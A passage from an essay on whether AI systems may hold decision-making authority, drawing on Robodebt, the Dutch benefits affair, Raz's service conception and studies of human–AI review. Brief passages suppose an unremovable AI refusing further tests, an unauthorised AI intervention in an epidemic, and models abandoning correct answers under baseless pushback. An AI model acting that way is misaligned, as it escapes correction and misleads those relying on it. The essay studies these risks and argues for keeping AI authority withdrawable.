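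People who objected had to find payslips that were sometimes years old, although the department had the power to ask employers for them. Some went to a tribunal and won. In 2017 one of the tribunal's members, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people couldn't cite them. The government did not concede this point until November 2019, in a Federal Court case. By then it had taken about A$751 million from some 381,000 people.

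### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Of the three systems, the Dutch one came closest to AI, because from 2013 the authority used a statistical model that learned from past applications which new ones to check more closely. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (2020) found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen to assess risk, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the official who received a high-risk case was not told why the model had selected it.

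Officials then checked the parents' paperwork, and the faults they found were often real, such as a missing signature or receipt. They did not check whether the faults were signs of fraud. The penalty was also out of proportion. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid €300 of the costs herself might have to repay the full amount.

Parents' objections failed partly because the authority often wouldn't tell them what was missing, as a parliamentary committee described in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), and because it gave judges incomplete files. The courts also shared the authority's view of the law. For years the Council of State, the highest administrative court, held that the statute required full repayment, but in October 2019 it ruled that the same statute allowed smaller repayments. A large part of the injustice therefore came from human judges reading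 the law too strictly, which a better risk model would not have prevented.

### What carries over to modern AI

These cases are weak evidence of how accurately a current model would decide. A language model can read a letter of complaint, which Horizon couldn't, and it can ask for payslips and notice that someone was out of work for half the year. Most current models would probably see the flaw in Robodebt's averaging if anyone asked them. But the Australian government had already heard about the flaw from its own lawyers, and the same government would have been operating the more capable system.

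The problem of who has to prove what does carry over to AI. The person challenging the output usually has the fewest records, and this will be just as true when a company runs an AI system on its own servers. A language model's output may be harder to challenge because the model can supply a persuasive explanation of a wrong number, whereas Horizon just printed the number. Kidron asked in the March debate how lawyers would learn to deal with information that "seems plausible but is false". PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposes that courts examine complex probabilistic systems more closely than simple regulated devices and that the prosecution, not the defendant, should have to prove reliability. (Separately, Utah has had a rule on machine-generated evidence in force since March 2026.) In the office dispute, the equivalent would be to make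 the operator prove that the tested version ran on the complete file, since only the operator has the logs.

Robodebt also shows that an appeal can succeed for one person without fixing the fault for everyone else. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people affected by AI decisions need an impartial review, with remedies that correct the rule as well as the outcome. He is concerned with perceived legitimacy and warns against treating audits and benchmarks as proof of it, but his proposal is at least as useful for accuracy. If Carney's first ruling had required the department to recheck every averaged debt, the scheme might have ended more than two years earlier.

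### When every copy makes the same mistake

An appeal helps only if the second decision-maker is likely to see what the first one missed. Suppose a benefits agency must decide 100,000 cases. Human judges get 10% of them wrong, and their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't make the next judge more likely to repeat it. An AI model gets only 5% wrong, but its errors all involve the same kind of claimant, perhaps people with several short jobs. Everyone whose case was wrongly decided appeals, and nobody else does.

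The human judges start with 10,000 errors. A second judge gets 10% of those appeals wrong, which leaves 1,000. The model starts with 5,000 errors, and an appeal to the same model leaves all 5,000, because it makes the same mistake again. The result changes with who hears the appeal:

| First decision | Appeal | Errors at first | Errors after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Another human, independent errors | 10,000 | 1,000 |
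| Model | The same model | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Model | A different model that shares half of the first one's errors | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Model | A human, independent errors | 5,000 | 500 |
| Model | A different model with a 5% error rate, independent errors | 5,000 | 250 |

The comparison between humans and a single model depends heavily on who appeals. If only half of the wronged claimants appeal, the human system ends with 5,500 errors, more than the model makes. About 56% of them must appeal for the human system to match the model. In practice, some claimants who rightly lost also appeal. If everyone who lost appealed, the second human judge would overturn 10% of the correct decisions against claimants, and the human system would be back at 10,000 errors. Many people paid their Robodebt demands without contesting them, so a high rate of appeal is a generous assumption.

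But the total doesn't show who bears the errors. If the 5,000 errors cover everyone with several short jobs, each of those people is certain to get a wrong decision, however often they appeal. In the human system with full appeals, they would each have a 1% chance of a wrong final decision, the same as everyone else. A government that looked only at the totals could choose the model even though it decides every case in that small group wrongly.

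Using several models helps if they make different mistakes, but buying them from different companies doesn't guarantee that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. Both papers tested models that are now old, mostly on questions with fixed answers, so an agency would have to measure how often models make the same mistakes on its own cases before relying on a second model for appeals.

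### Human judges share errors too

The example makes human judges look better than they are by assuming that their errors are independent. Real judges attend similar law schools, follow the same precedents and often share the prejudices of their time. Dutch parents could appeal to one human after another for years and lose each time for the same reason. The English courts that convicted subpostmasters had separate judges and juries, yet hundreds of them accepted the same faulty evidence.

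Suppose that, in the example, half of the judges' 10,000 errors come from a precedent that every judge follows, and the rest are independent. Appeals correct nearly all of the independent errors but none of the shared ones, leaving about 5,300, slightly more than the model's 5,000. The judges no longer do better than the model once a little under half of their errors are shared. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it must vary a great deal between areas of law.

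Human institutions have some protection because their members rarely all agree. Carney ruled against Robodebt while his government was still defending it, and a dissenting judge can give later courts an argument to adopt. There are no such dissenters among copies of one model. But once someone finds a model's error, the operator can correct it and rerun all 100,000 files within days. By contrast, Parliament had to pass a special act in 2024 to clear most of the Horizon convictions, some more than twenty years old.

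An agency that uses one model needs a way to find the error. It could send a random 1,000 of the 100,000 cases to human judges who haven't seen the model's decisions, since reviewers who have seen them may just agree. If the judges' errors are independent of the model's, they will disagree with it in about 140 cases. The judge will be wrong in 95 of these, so the agency would learn little from the overall rate of disagreement. But the judges will disagree with the model in about 90% of the cases of people with several short jobs, compared with 10% of the others. If the judges share the model's bias against such people, the sample will show nothing unusual.

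## Does deciding better give a right to decide?

Suppose testing has left no doubt that the AI arbitrator reads contracts better than the client, the contractor or any human arbitrator they could hire. That would make it an epistemic authority on the contract. The third premise of the argument for deference would also give it practical authority, so the client would owe $14,000 because the system told him to pay it.

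The strongest support for this premise is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls it the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority.

### Raz's service conception

Raz's leading example in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) was an arbitrator. Two people who take a dispute to her already have reasons to act one way or another, such as the terms of their contract, and her ruling should help them act on those reasons. Raz turned this idea into three general theses and later added a condition:

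- Dependence thesis: an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs and that bear on what they should do.
- Normal justification thesis: the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would probably do better at following the reasons B already has by treating A's directives as binding than by working from those reasons directly.
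- Preemption thesis: a legitimate authority's directive replaces some of B's own reasons and is not simply one more reason to weigh with them.
- Independence condition: the matter must be one on which it is better for B to act as reason requires than to decide for herself.

The preemption thesis prevents double counting. Suppose the arbitrator takes $6,000 off the client's $20,000 debt for the uneven floor and the delay. If the client then holds back another $3,000 because the floor is uneven, he counts the floor twice. He may still think the arbitrator undervalued the floor, but he may not act on that thought. However, *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (Hershovitz, 2003) explains that Raz thinks a directive replaces only the reasons the authority could take into account, and that a clearly mistaken order may replace none. An award of $140,000 on a $90,000 contract would be such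 a mistake.

The independence condition exists mainly to protect autonomy. People partly create the value in their lives by choosing their own projects and relationships. Even a system that predicted happy marriages very accurately would have no authority to choose anyone's spouse, because making that choice oneself is part of what makes a marriage worth having.

### Why the theory favours AI

The three theses don't require an authority to be popular or elected, so an AI system that met them would not need a vote. The theses concern how well people act when they follow an authority, which testers can at least try to measure. Kirby explains that for Raz, consent can decide marginal cases but normally can't justify an authority that fails the other conditions.

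Raz also had an answer to the complaint that obeying a machine means giving up one's own judgement. He compared following an authority to "being guided by any of the technical devices" that people use. A driver who follows her satnav through an unfamiliar city still relies on her own judgement, because she judged that it would find a better route than she could.

The theory gives experts authority only over people they would help, and only on questions where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself.

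### The AI arbitrator under each condition

The dependence thesis requires the system to base its decision on the contract, the invoices and the state of the floor. The system owner's wish to keep building firms as customers gives the client no reason to do anything, so an award that reflected this wish would breach the thesis even if the sum were right. Swapping the parties' names is a good test for this fault. But Kirby reads the thesis as also requiring the authority to try to weigh the reasons itself, and Raz wrote elsewhere that a directive can bind only if it is, or at least appears to be, someone's view of how people should act. If a language model has no views, it may be unable to issue binding directives of its own. One answer is that GPT-5's rulings in the car accident experiment changed correctly when the legally decisive fact changed, which is much of what people want from a judge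 who weighs reasons. If that answer fails, the arbitration association could adopt the system's awards as its own view.

The system easily meets the normal justification thesis, because it only has to do better than the people who would obey it. Suppose the contract requires the client to pay $13,000, but the client believes he owes $5,000 and the contractor believes she is due the full $20,000. An award of $14,000 is closer than either figure, but most competent strangers would also come closer than the parties. The human arbitrator meets the thesis too, and the theory has no simple rule for choosing between them. The theory therefore supports a weaker claim than the third premise. The parties have a reason to pick the AI system if it is better, but if they picked the human, they are bound by her award rather than the system's more accurate one.

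Authority under this thesis also varies from person to person. This is awkward in a dispute, because an award that bound only one side would not settle it. A retired construction judge might read the contract better than the system does, in which case the system might have no authority over her. But Hershovitz describes a sick doctor who knows slightly more about his illness than his colleague does, yet is too involved to judge it well, so the colleague can still be an authority for him. The retired judge would be in the sick doctor's position if the office were hers.

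Preemption still allows people to challenge decisions affected by faults that tests miss. If the upload page silently rejected the client's photographs, the system could not take them into account, so its award doesn't replace the reasons they give him. He has grounds to reopen the case however good the model is.

A dispute over an unpaid invoice easily meets the independence condition, because neither party's life goes better for having interpreted the contract personally. The choice of school in the South African case is different, because parents who agree with each other have a strong claim to choose their children's school themselves, even if a system would choose better.

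In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. How much they need to inquire depends on how important the matter is. For a $20,000 dispute, name-swapping tests and a record of past awards might be enough. A prison sentence would require far more evidence, and current methods of testing honesty can't provide it.

### "Just 'cause you're smarter than me"

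Estlund's expert/boss fallacy directly challenges Raz, since both writers discuss people who do know better. In *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, Himma rejects Raz's normal justification thesis both as a guide to whom a person should accept as an authority and as a test of whether a state is morally legitimate. A patient may be foolish to ignore a good doctor's prescription, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to hold him down and inject him.

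Raz can reply that the independence condition rules out the injection because patients should make decisions about their own bodies. He also accepted that his conditions are not always sufficient and that other moral considerations may matter. These replies protect his theory but weaken the case for AI authority. If authority sometimes requires more than better decisions, no accuracy test can show that a system meets the other requirements.

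The doctor is a poor model for a dispute, though. She can leave the patient to follow his own judgement, but if nobody rules on the client's last $20,000, the client keeps the money. Somebody has to decide, and the human arbitrator needs an answer to "what makes you boss?" as much as the AI system does. Her answer is that the parties appointed her, not that she is wiser than they are.

### Whom does the loser answer to?

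Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. Suppose a woman who overspends would save more if she treated the limits in her budgeting app as orders. That gives her an excellent reason to do so, but if she breaks a limit, she hasn't wronged the app or anyone else. For Darwall, a real authority is one whose orders people are accountable for obeying, and being useful doesn't create that accountability.

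Defenders of Raz answer that he was stating when orders are binding, not inferring that they are binding from the fact that it is useful to treat them so. This clears him of a bad inference, but it doesn't explain why the woman would owe anyone obedience.

Arbitration suggests a better reply to Darwall's objection. If a client promises a contractor that he will accept an AI system's award and then refuses to pay, he wrongs the contractor. The system itself needs no standing to complain. Some crop insurance already works this way, paying farmers when a rain gauge records less than an agreed amount. The reading triggers the payment, but the insurer owes it to the farmer. The objection is therefore strong against a system that claims authority by itself, but weak where people have promised one another to accept its output.

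### Could a better decision-maker replace democracy?

People care how governments reach decisions, not only whether the decisions are good. Hershovitz points out that they don't feel this way about every expert. He doesn't care whether his guitar teacher learned her methods from academic theory or from experience, provided he improves. But many people would object to a law made behind closed doors, even a good one. He argues that in a democracy, people ideally bind themselves by deciding together, as members of a football team do when they choose which tournament to enter. Raz asks what gives some people a right to rule others, which assumes a division between rulers and subjects that this ideal rejects. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, likewise argues that sound outcomes can't fully explain democratic authority.

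Hershovitz admits that the ideal has what he calls a problem of losers, because it is hard to say that people who voted against a law have bound themselves to obey it. He leaves the problem open, but the losers did at least have a vote, which they would not have under a system that issued laws by itself.

Raz could try to accommodate the objection by extending his independence condition from individuals to communities. On some matters, such as how much to tax inheritances, it might be more important that the people decide together than that they decide correctly. This extension would fit his theory well, but it would remove AI's claim to authority over those matters.

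The objection is much weaker against AI judges. Litigants don't vote on verdicts, and most countries don't elect their judges. If a parliament may send disputes to unelected judges, Hershovitz's argument gives no obvious reason why it may not send some disputes to an AI system that applies parliament's laws.

### What the people bound must be able to know

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, uses the example of a yacht club to show that Raz's requirement that legitimacy be knowable creates trouble for any authority. A member might follow the board's rules because this will probably turn out better, without believing that the board has any right to make them. Similarly, a client who pays an AI system's award for this reason makes a sensible bet, but doesn't know that the system has authority over him. Placani also argues that people sometimes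 can't compare the value of a correct decision with the value of making it themselves, and that the requirements of reason may be too vague for people to tell whether they are meeting them better.

The last two difficulties depend on the case. Few people would struggle to weigh getting an invoice right against working it out themselves. Vagueness matters more on questions with no agreed answer to check against, such as whether a delay was reasonable, because the parties can't easily know that the system answers them better than they would. Most people who obey human courts probably have nothing better than a sensible bet either.

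Kirby finds a deeper conflict in Raz's writing. Some of it implies that an authority is legitimate only if the people under it reliably believe that it is, and some implies that this belief isn't required. If the belief is required, people who obey are relying on their own judgement, as Raz wanted, but the authority does not bind anyone who doubts its legitimacy, even for bad reasons. Without the requirement, the authority binds doubters too, but Raz can no longer say that they are relying on their own judgement.

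The second reading has an odd result for AI. If a developer ran excellent tests but kept them secret, the client would have a duty to obey because of those tests, even though he had every reason to be suspicious. A requirement between the two readings seems fairer. The people the system binds must have access to evidence that would convince a reasonable person, whether or not a particular client looks at it.

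### The publicity requirement

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, makes a similar demand on behalf of the whole political community, that reasonably competent citizens be able to find out whether those in power have a right to it and are using it properly. He rejects the idea that competence gives a right to power. Even wise decisions made by proper procedures aren't enough, he argues, because power over others also needs their authorisation, usually through democratic processes, and people can't meaningfully authorise what they can't see.

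Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer secretly choose 1,000 litter constables and keeps no record of its choice. One of them orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to act if the constable can't prove that he is one, even though the town did appoint him. An AI award without proof of which model produced it has a similar defect. FlashProve or something like it could supply that proof.

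Lazar requires only that the people in charge could explain the system if asked, in terms an ordinary citizen could follow, not that they explain every ruling. The explanation should cover the system's rules and evidence, whether small changes in a file would reverse the outcome, and who is responsible for the system. Testers can produce much of this more easily for an AI system than for a judge. Lazar's later essay *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) also argues against simply eliminating algorithmic power, which can be acceptable if it has justified aims, follows legitimate procedures and is held by those with the authority to use it.

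Lazar's harder demand is that people understand the reasons for the decisions that govern them. A man who bases every decision on his horoscope, and happens to do well, governs his own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they were right. Lazar thinks a community that relies on models nobody understands resembles this man. The comparison is unfair if the system is well tested, because its success, unlike the man's, would not be luck. But if nobody understood the system, the community still couldn't say whether it agreed with the values behind a ruling, such as one on whether to award the cost of repairing a floor or a smaller sum for lost enjoyment.

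In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk criticises the popular method of explaining a decision by telling people what they would have to change to get a different result. An algorithm used in child protection might tell parents to move house or get psychiatric treatment if they want to keep their child. The parents would know what to do but not whether the demand made sense, and they would hardly dare refuse. Publishing the technical details mostly empowers experts at private companies. Pamuk prefers a justification of the whole system against standards set through politics, which citizens can dispute together. She accepts that people can gain power by following a system's directions, but insists that "empowering subjection is still subjection". Raz would answer that subjection is justified if it serves the people who obey, but Pamuk thinks those people need some power to dispute whether it does.

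### Do people owe one another a human judge?

Explanations would not satisfy everyone. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expect arguments about AI's errors to weaken as the technology improves, so they look for a different reason to keep human judges. They propose that in a democracy, people who judge others should be subject to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day stand trial herself, and she decides with that in mind. An AI system can't go to prison, so it can't take the defendant's place.

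This principle explains the appeal of juries well but fits professional judges less well. A judge on a secure salary who evicts tenants is unlikely ever to face eviction. Citizens who adopt an AI court could also claim a kind of role reversal, since any of them might have to appear before it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that someone who voted for the court five years ago isn't looking at the defendant today. That answer has some force in a criminal trial but hardly any in a dispute between companies.

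*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), by Susienka, reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to human dignity. She argues that a person facing life in prison, or the refusal of life-saving treatment, deserves to have the decision made by someone who appreciates what it means for a human life. She calls this bearing the moral weight, and argues that an AI system doesn't do it even if every human expert agrees with its ruling. She thinks people who hand such decisions to AI also degrade themselves, because they give up a responsibility they have for one another. She limits the claim to some high-stakes cases and leaves the public to debate which ones.

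Susienka's argument is hard to assess without counting the wrongful convictions that a more accurate AI court would avoid. Suppose human courts wrongly convict 200 of every 10,000 defendants and an AI court would wrongly convict 100. Insisting on human judges would then send another 100 innocent people to prison, and they might reasonably ask how this respects their dignity. Letting defendants waive the right to a human judge would prevent many of these convictions, because those who preferred the more accurate court could choose it. But a waiver would not answer the part of her argument about the people who hand over the decision. Many human judges also fail her standard. For example, a judge who hears sixty cases in a morning can't bear much moral weight for any of them.

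Two earlier articles defend machine decisions more directly. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that people should judge a judge by its output. If a program's opinions persuade expert readers at least as well as those of human judges, it doesn't matter whether the program understands anything, just as a patient wants an accurate diagnosis and needn't care what produced it. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), examines four possible grounds for such a right: overall accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and harm to others. He finds that none of them supports a general right to a human decision, and proposes instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". (Susienka lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision, but his article argues against a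 general one.)

A persuasive opinion can support a wrong ruling, and this weakness in Volokh's test matters more now than in 2019 because language models are very good at writing persuasively. Expert readers would have to check the record as well as the prose. Huq's argument is harder to answer, because those who want a right to a human decision must name an interest that human decisions actually serve. An AI system might also provide most of the usual candidates, such as a hearing and an answer to one's arguments.

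Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, rejects the comparison with medicine, where an operation that goes well is good whether a surgeon or a robot performed it. Law may be different because its authority may depend on people deliberating and justifying themselves to one another. If it does, a perfect imitation of legal reasoning would not be law in the full sense. Avery calls this an open question. Some of his evidence shows that people see less authority in law written by machines, but this bears only on perceived legitimacy.

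Volokh and Avery may each be right about different parts of a court's work. When a court decides what a client owes a contractor, the parties mainly want the result, so the medical comparison is fair. A criminal court also condemns the person it convicts, on behalf of everyone else. A machine might correctly report that someone deserves condemnation, but it is doubtful that it can condemn them.

### Authority that the parties chose

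Most of these objections fail when both sides knowingly choose an AI arbitrator for a commercial dispute. Their consent answers Estlund's question, as a patient's consent does for a surgeon. Their promise to each other satisfies Darwall's demand for accountability. Few people would say that a contractor owes her client a human judge if neither of them wants one.

Consent matters more here than Raz allows. Neighbours who agree to settle a boundary dispute by tossing a coin are bound by the result, even though the coin can't show where the boundary lies. Raz might rightly reply that they had a reason to end the quarrel and the coin helped them do it, but without their agreement the coin would have had no authority. Hershovitz sides with Raz that consent generally can't make an illegitimate government legitimate, since agreeing to obey a wicked ruler is like promising to commit an atrocity,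 but a $20,000 dispute over a floor carries no such danger.

The demands for knowledge still apply, because consent is worth little if the parties don't know what they are agreeing to. An operator who swaps in a cheaper model after they sign has no more right to bind them than the Quebec arbitrator had. Consent is also weak when a phone company puts an AI arbitration clause in a contract that every customer must accept, because a customer who has no other way to get a phone has hardly chosen the arbitrator. The parties also can't consent for others. Divorced parents may agree to let a system divide their furniture, but their agreement doesn't settle what they owe their children.

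### Authority that voters can withdraw

Suppose that a parliament sends all small claims to an AI court, whether or not the parties consent, and the next parliament can abolish the court. On Lazar's account, the voters' authorisation can take the place of individual consent. The AI system needs no right of its own to rule, because parliament has that right and exercises it through the system, as it does through judges. Accuracy is a reason for parliament to choose the system rather than the source of the system's authority. This also answers Himma and Estlund, provided that parliament itself is legitimate.

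The publicity requirement applies fully here, because voters can't decide whether to keep a court they can't examine. A government that bought the system from a company and accepted the company's claim of trade secrecy would fail the requirement, no matter how accurate the rulings were. The arguments from role reversal and dignity also still apply, mainly to criminal trials and cases such as the removal of a child, but they are much weaker for parking fines.

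Elections are a poor remedy for a small group. If the system wrongly rejects nearly every claim from people who have held several short jobs, the majority may still vote to keep it. Those people need an appeal that can correct the rule, because they are too few to win an election about it. Voters must also be able to withdraw the system's authority in practice, which requires paying some human judges to keep deciding cases. If a country closes its human courts and after twenty years has nobody left who has ever decided a case, voters who dismiss the AI court will have nothing to replace it with.

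### Authority that nobody can withdraw

Every objection still applies to an AI system that people cannot remove, and Raz's theory also counts against it. On his account, an authority is legitimate only while it helps people act better than they would without it. A system might meet this condition when people install it and fail it ten years later, after the law has changed or an update has gone wrong. People could then replace an ordinary authority, but a system they cannot remove would keep its power after losing the right to use it. It could also refuse further tests, and people could then no longer know whether it was legitimate.

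The best argument for giving an AI permanent authority is that people may want to protect a good decision-maker from their own worst moments. They already do this to some extent by giving judges tenure, so that an angry majority can't sack them after an unpopular ruling. But judges retire and die, and most countries can amend their constitutions. A generation that permanently installed an AI ruler would bind people not yet born, who never agreed to it and could not reverse the decision if it was a mistake.

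Lazar accepts that the moral importance of a task can sometimes override a lack of authority. If officials were about to let an epidemic spread and only an AI system could stop it, the system's intervention might be justified even though nobody had authorised it. But that would not give the system a right to stay in charge once the epidemic was over.

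## Should people set aside their own judgement or keep a veto?

Even if voters can abolish an AI court, someone still has to decide what to do with each of its rulings. Suppose the human arbitrator has read the file on the office dispute and thinks the client owes $11,000. She then opens the system's draft award, which is for $14,000. She knows the system has a better record than she does. She could sign the draft, replace it with her own figure, or choose a figure in between.

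### Zagzebski's case for preemption

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski's theory implies that the arbitrator should believe the draft if she accepts the system as an authority on the contract. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Zagzebski applies Raz's preemption thesis to belief, so that an authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons for believing something. The arbitrator's own reading of the delay clause should then no longer affect what she believes about it.

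Zagzebski bases this deference on self-trust. According to *Epistemic Authority*, Baril's review of Zagzebski's book, a person may defer if she conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely than working the matter out herself to give her a belief that survives her later reflection. Zagzebski thinks even thermometers and GPS systems can be authorities in this sense.

The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose that in disputes with a yes-or-no answer, the system is right 90% of the time and the arbitrator 70%, and that their errors are independent. If she always adopts the system's answer, she will be right 90% of the time. If she gives her own view some weight by overriding the system in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right 80% of the time and make twice as many errors.

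People also need to trust that an authority is sincere when it tells them something. Zagzebski argues that because we naturally say what we believe and other people are like us, we have some reason to think they are sincere too. This argument doesn't cover a language model, which is not like us in the relevant way. People can trust a thermometer without such an argument because it can't lie. The arbitrator's trust in the system has to rest on honesty tests, despite their limits.

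### Can an AI system be an epistemic authority?

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that it can, in a functional sense. As Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) summarise his view in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, users relate to AI much as laypeople relate to experts. The system knows more, users can't fully follow how it reaches its answers, and they defer to it.

Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies that nothing can be an epistemic authority unless it can be held accountable. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) likewise denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, even if their predictions are highly accurate. These objections are stronger against practical authority than against epistemic authority. People are right to believe a good thermometer, even though nobody can hold it accountable. But accountability helps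 keep human experts careful, so without it users need other evidence that a system is still reliable.

### Lange's objections to preemption

Lange rejects preemption, and argues that three standard objections to it grow stronger when the authority is an AI.

A layperson may know something that an authority doesn't. For example, a client might remember a phone call in which a contractor agreed to a later date. He would probably mention it to a human expert, but he may assume that an AI system with a superb record, whose reasoning he can't follow, has already taken it into account.

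People can also become trapped in a community that trusts the wrong authorities. Lange thinks AI makes escape harder, because it can shape what its users read and doesn't show the hesitation or self-doubt that might reveal that a human expert is failing.

The third objection is that preemption requires people to give up their own reasons. Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority*, argues against Zagzebski that someone who has reasons for a belief but doesn't use them is no longer justified in holding it. A human expert can usually supply other reasons in their place. In Lange's example, a doctor adopts an AI diagnosis without knowing which features of the case it depended on, so she gives up her own medical reasoning and gets no other reasons to replace it.

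This last objection applies more to image classifiers than to current language models, which can write pages of reasons and often state their doubts. But readable reasons carry a different risk. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that displayed reasoning makes a system look like a thinking colleague, which makes people more willing to defer to it. The researchers would discourage asking models to give users reasons at all. That goes too far for arbitration, because the losing party needs reasons to appeal. The paper also doesn't test the effect experimentally, so it doesn't show how large it is.

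### The total evidence view

Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which an authority's verdict is one strong reason to be weighed with the others one has. He turns this into a rule. Users should defer to a recognised AI authority unless one of four conditions holds:

- Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated, as when a system tested on American contracts receives one from Quebec.
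- Reliability undermining: there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as a failed name-swapping test.
- Conflicting authority: a human or AI of comparable reliability disagrees.
- Novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider, such as photographs that never reached it.

In the last case, Lange suggests that the user could give the system the missing reason and ask again. The second answer is useful only if the system responds to the evidence and not to the pressure. Alnasser and colleagues had 14 models answer questions, then challenged the answers with stock phrases that contained no new evidence, such as "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65% of responses and abandoned it in 15%. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim less than 1% of the time, but a small DeepSeek model did so 40% of the time. The arbitrator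 could check for this by also sending the system an equally firm objection that contains no evidence. If the system gives way to both objections, its change of answer is not evidence that her reason was good.

### Is this just preemption with exceptions?

Under Lange's rule, users should defer in routine cases, where none of the four conditions holds, and their own reasons make no difference. Defenders of preemption allow exceptions too. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a version on which people may rationally disagree with an authority, but only in a limited range of cases.

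The difference is in how confident people should be. In the example with a 90% system and a 70% arbitrator, the system is right about 95% of the time when the two agree and 79% when they disagree. If the arbitrator ignored her own view, she would be 90% confident either way. She should accept the system's answer in both cases, but she has good reason to want a second opinion when they disagree. Disagreements make up 340 of every 1,000 cases and include 70 of the system's 100 errors. If she sent every disagreement to a third decision-maker who was independent and right 90% of the time, total errors would fall from 100 to 64.

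With sums of money, even the best answer can change. Suppose the system's estimates of repair costs are typically off by $1,000 and the arbitrator's by $2,000, again independently. The most accurate combination gives the system's figure four times the weight of hers. In the office dispute that comes to $13,400, and its typical error is about $890, smaller than the system's own. So the track-record argument is wrong about estimates of this kind, because a less reliable judge still adds information. Lange's rule also misses this, since it would have the arbitrator sign the $14,000 award unless one of his conditions held, although his definition of the total evidence view tells her to combine the reasons. (Averaging makes no sense if the two figures differ because of a yes-or-no question, such as whether a clause applies at all.)

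Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes how researchers pooled diagnoses by people and AI systems for more than 2,100 realistic written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than people or AI alone, because people and AI made systematically different errors.

### When a veto helps

A veto lets the arbitrator replace the system's answer with her own. Let *a* be the chance that the system is right and *h* the chance that she is. On a yes-or-no question with independent errors, the chance that the system is right when they disagree is:

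*a*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

With accuracies of 90% and 70%, this is 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or about 79%. If she overrides the system whenever they disagree, her answers replace its own, and accuracy falls from 90% to 70%.

Now suppose she used to price building repairs for a living and is right 95% of the time about whether a repair bill is reasonable, while the system is still right 90% of the time. When they disagree on these questions, the system is right only 32% of the time (0.045 ÷ 0.14), so her veto helps. If 200 of 1,000 cases depend on repair bills and she overrides the system only in those, she will do so 28 times and be right in 19 of them. Total errors fall from 100 to 90.

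The gain depends on her knowing where her expertise lies. If she is no better on repair bills than on anything else, the same policy adds 40 errors, so it is worth following only if there is more than an 80% chance that her expertise is real. The bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang is discouraging, since most judges who overrode the algorithm did worse than it did, though they presumably thought they had a good reason.

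### What experiments on human review have found

The calculations assume that the arbitrator makes up her own mind before seeing the draft. Most reviewers see the machine's answer first, and it influences them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, who classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

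Better systems may make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI help of varying quality in judging job applications. Those with better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those with worse AI.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone. It tended to do better than either when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The argument for deference assumes that the AI decides better, and in those cases this result counts against adding a human reviewer. However, the experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before today's models, and they cover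 tasks as different as classifying images and writing code.

A reanalysis suggests that many of these experiments gave people little chance to do well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that participants typically had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no information about which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback of that kind. The researchers measured how far the combination beat the better of person and AI, in standard deviations:

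| What participants received | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 |
| Feedback | +0.12 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 |
| AI explanations with feedback | +0.30 |

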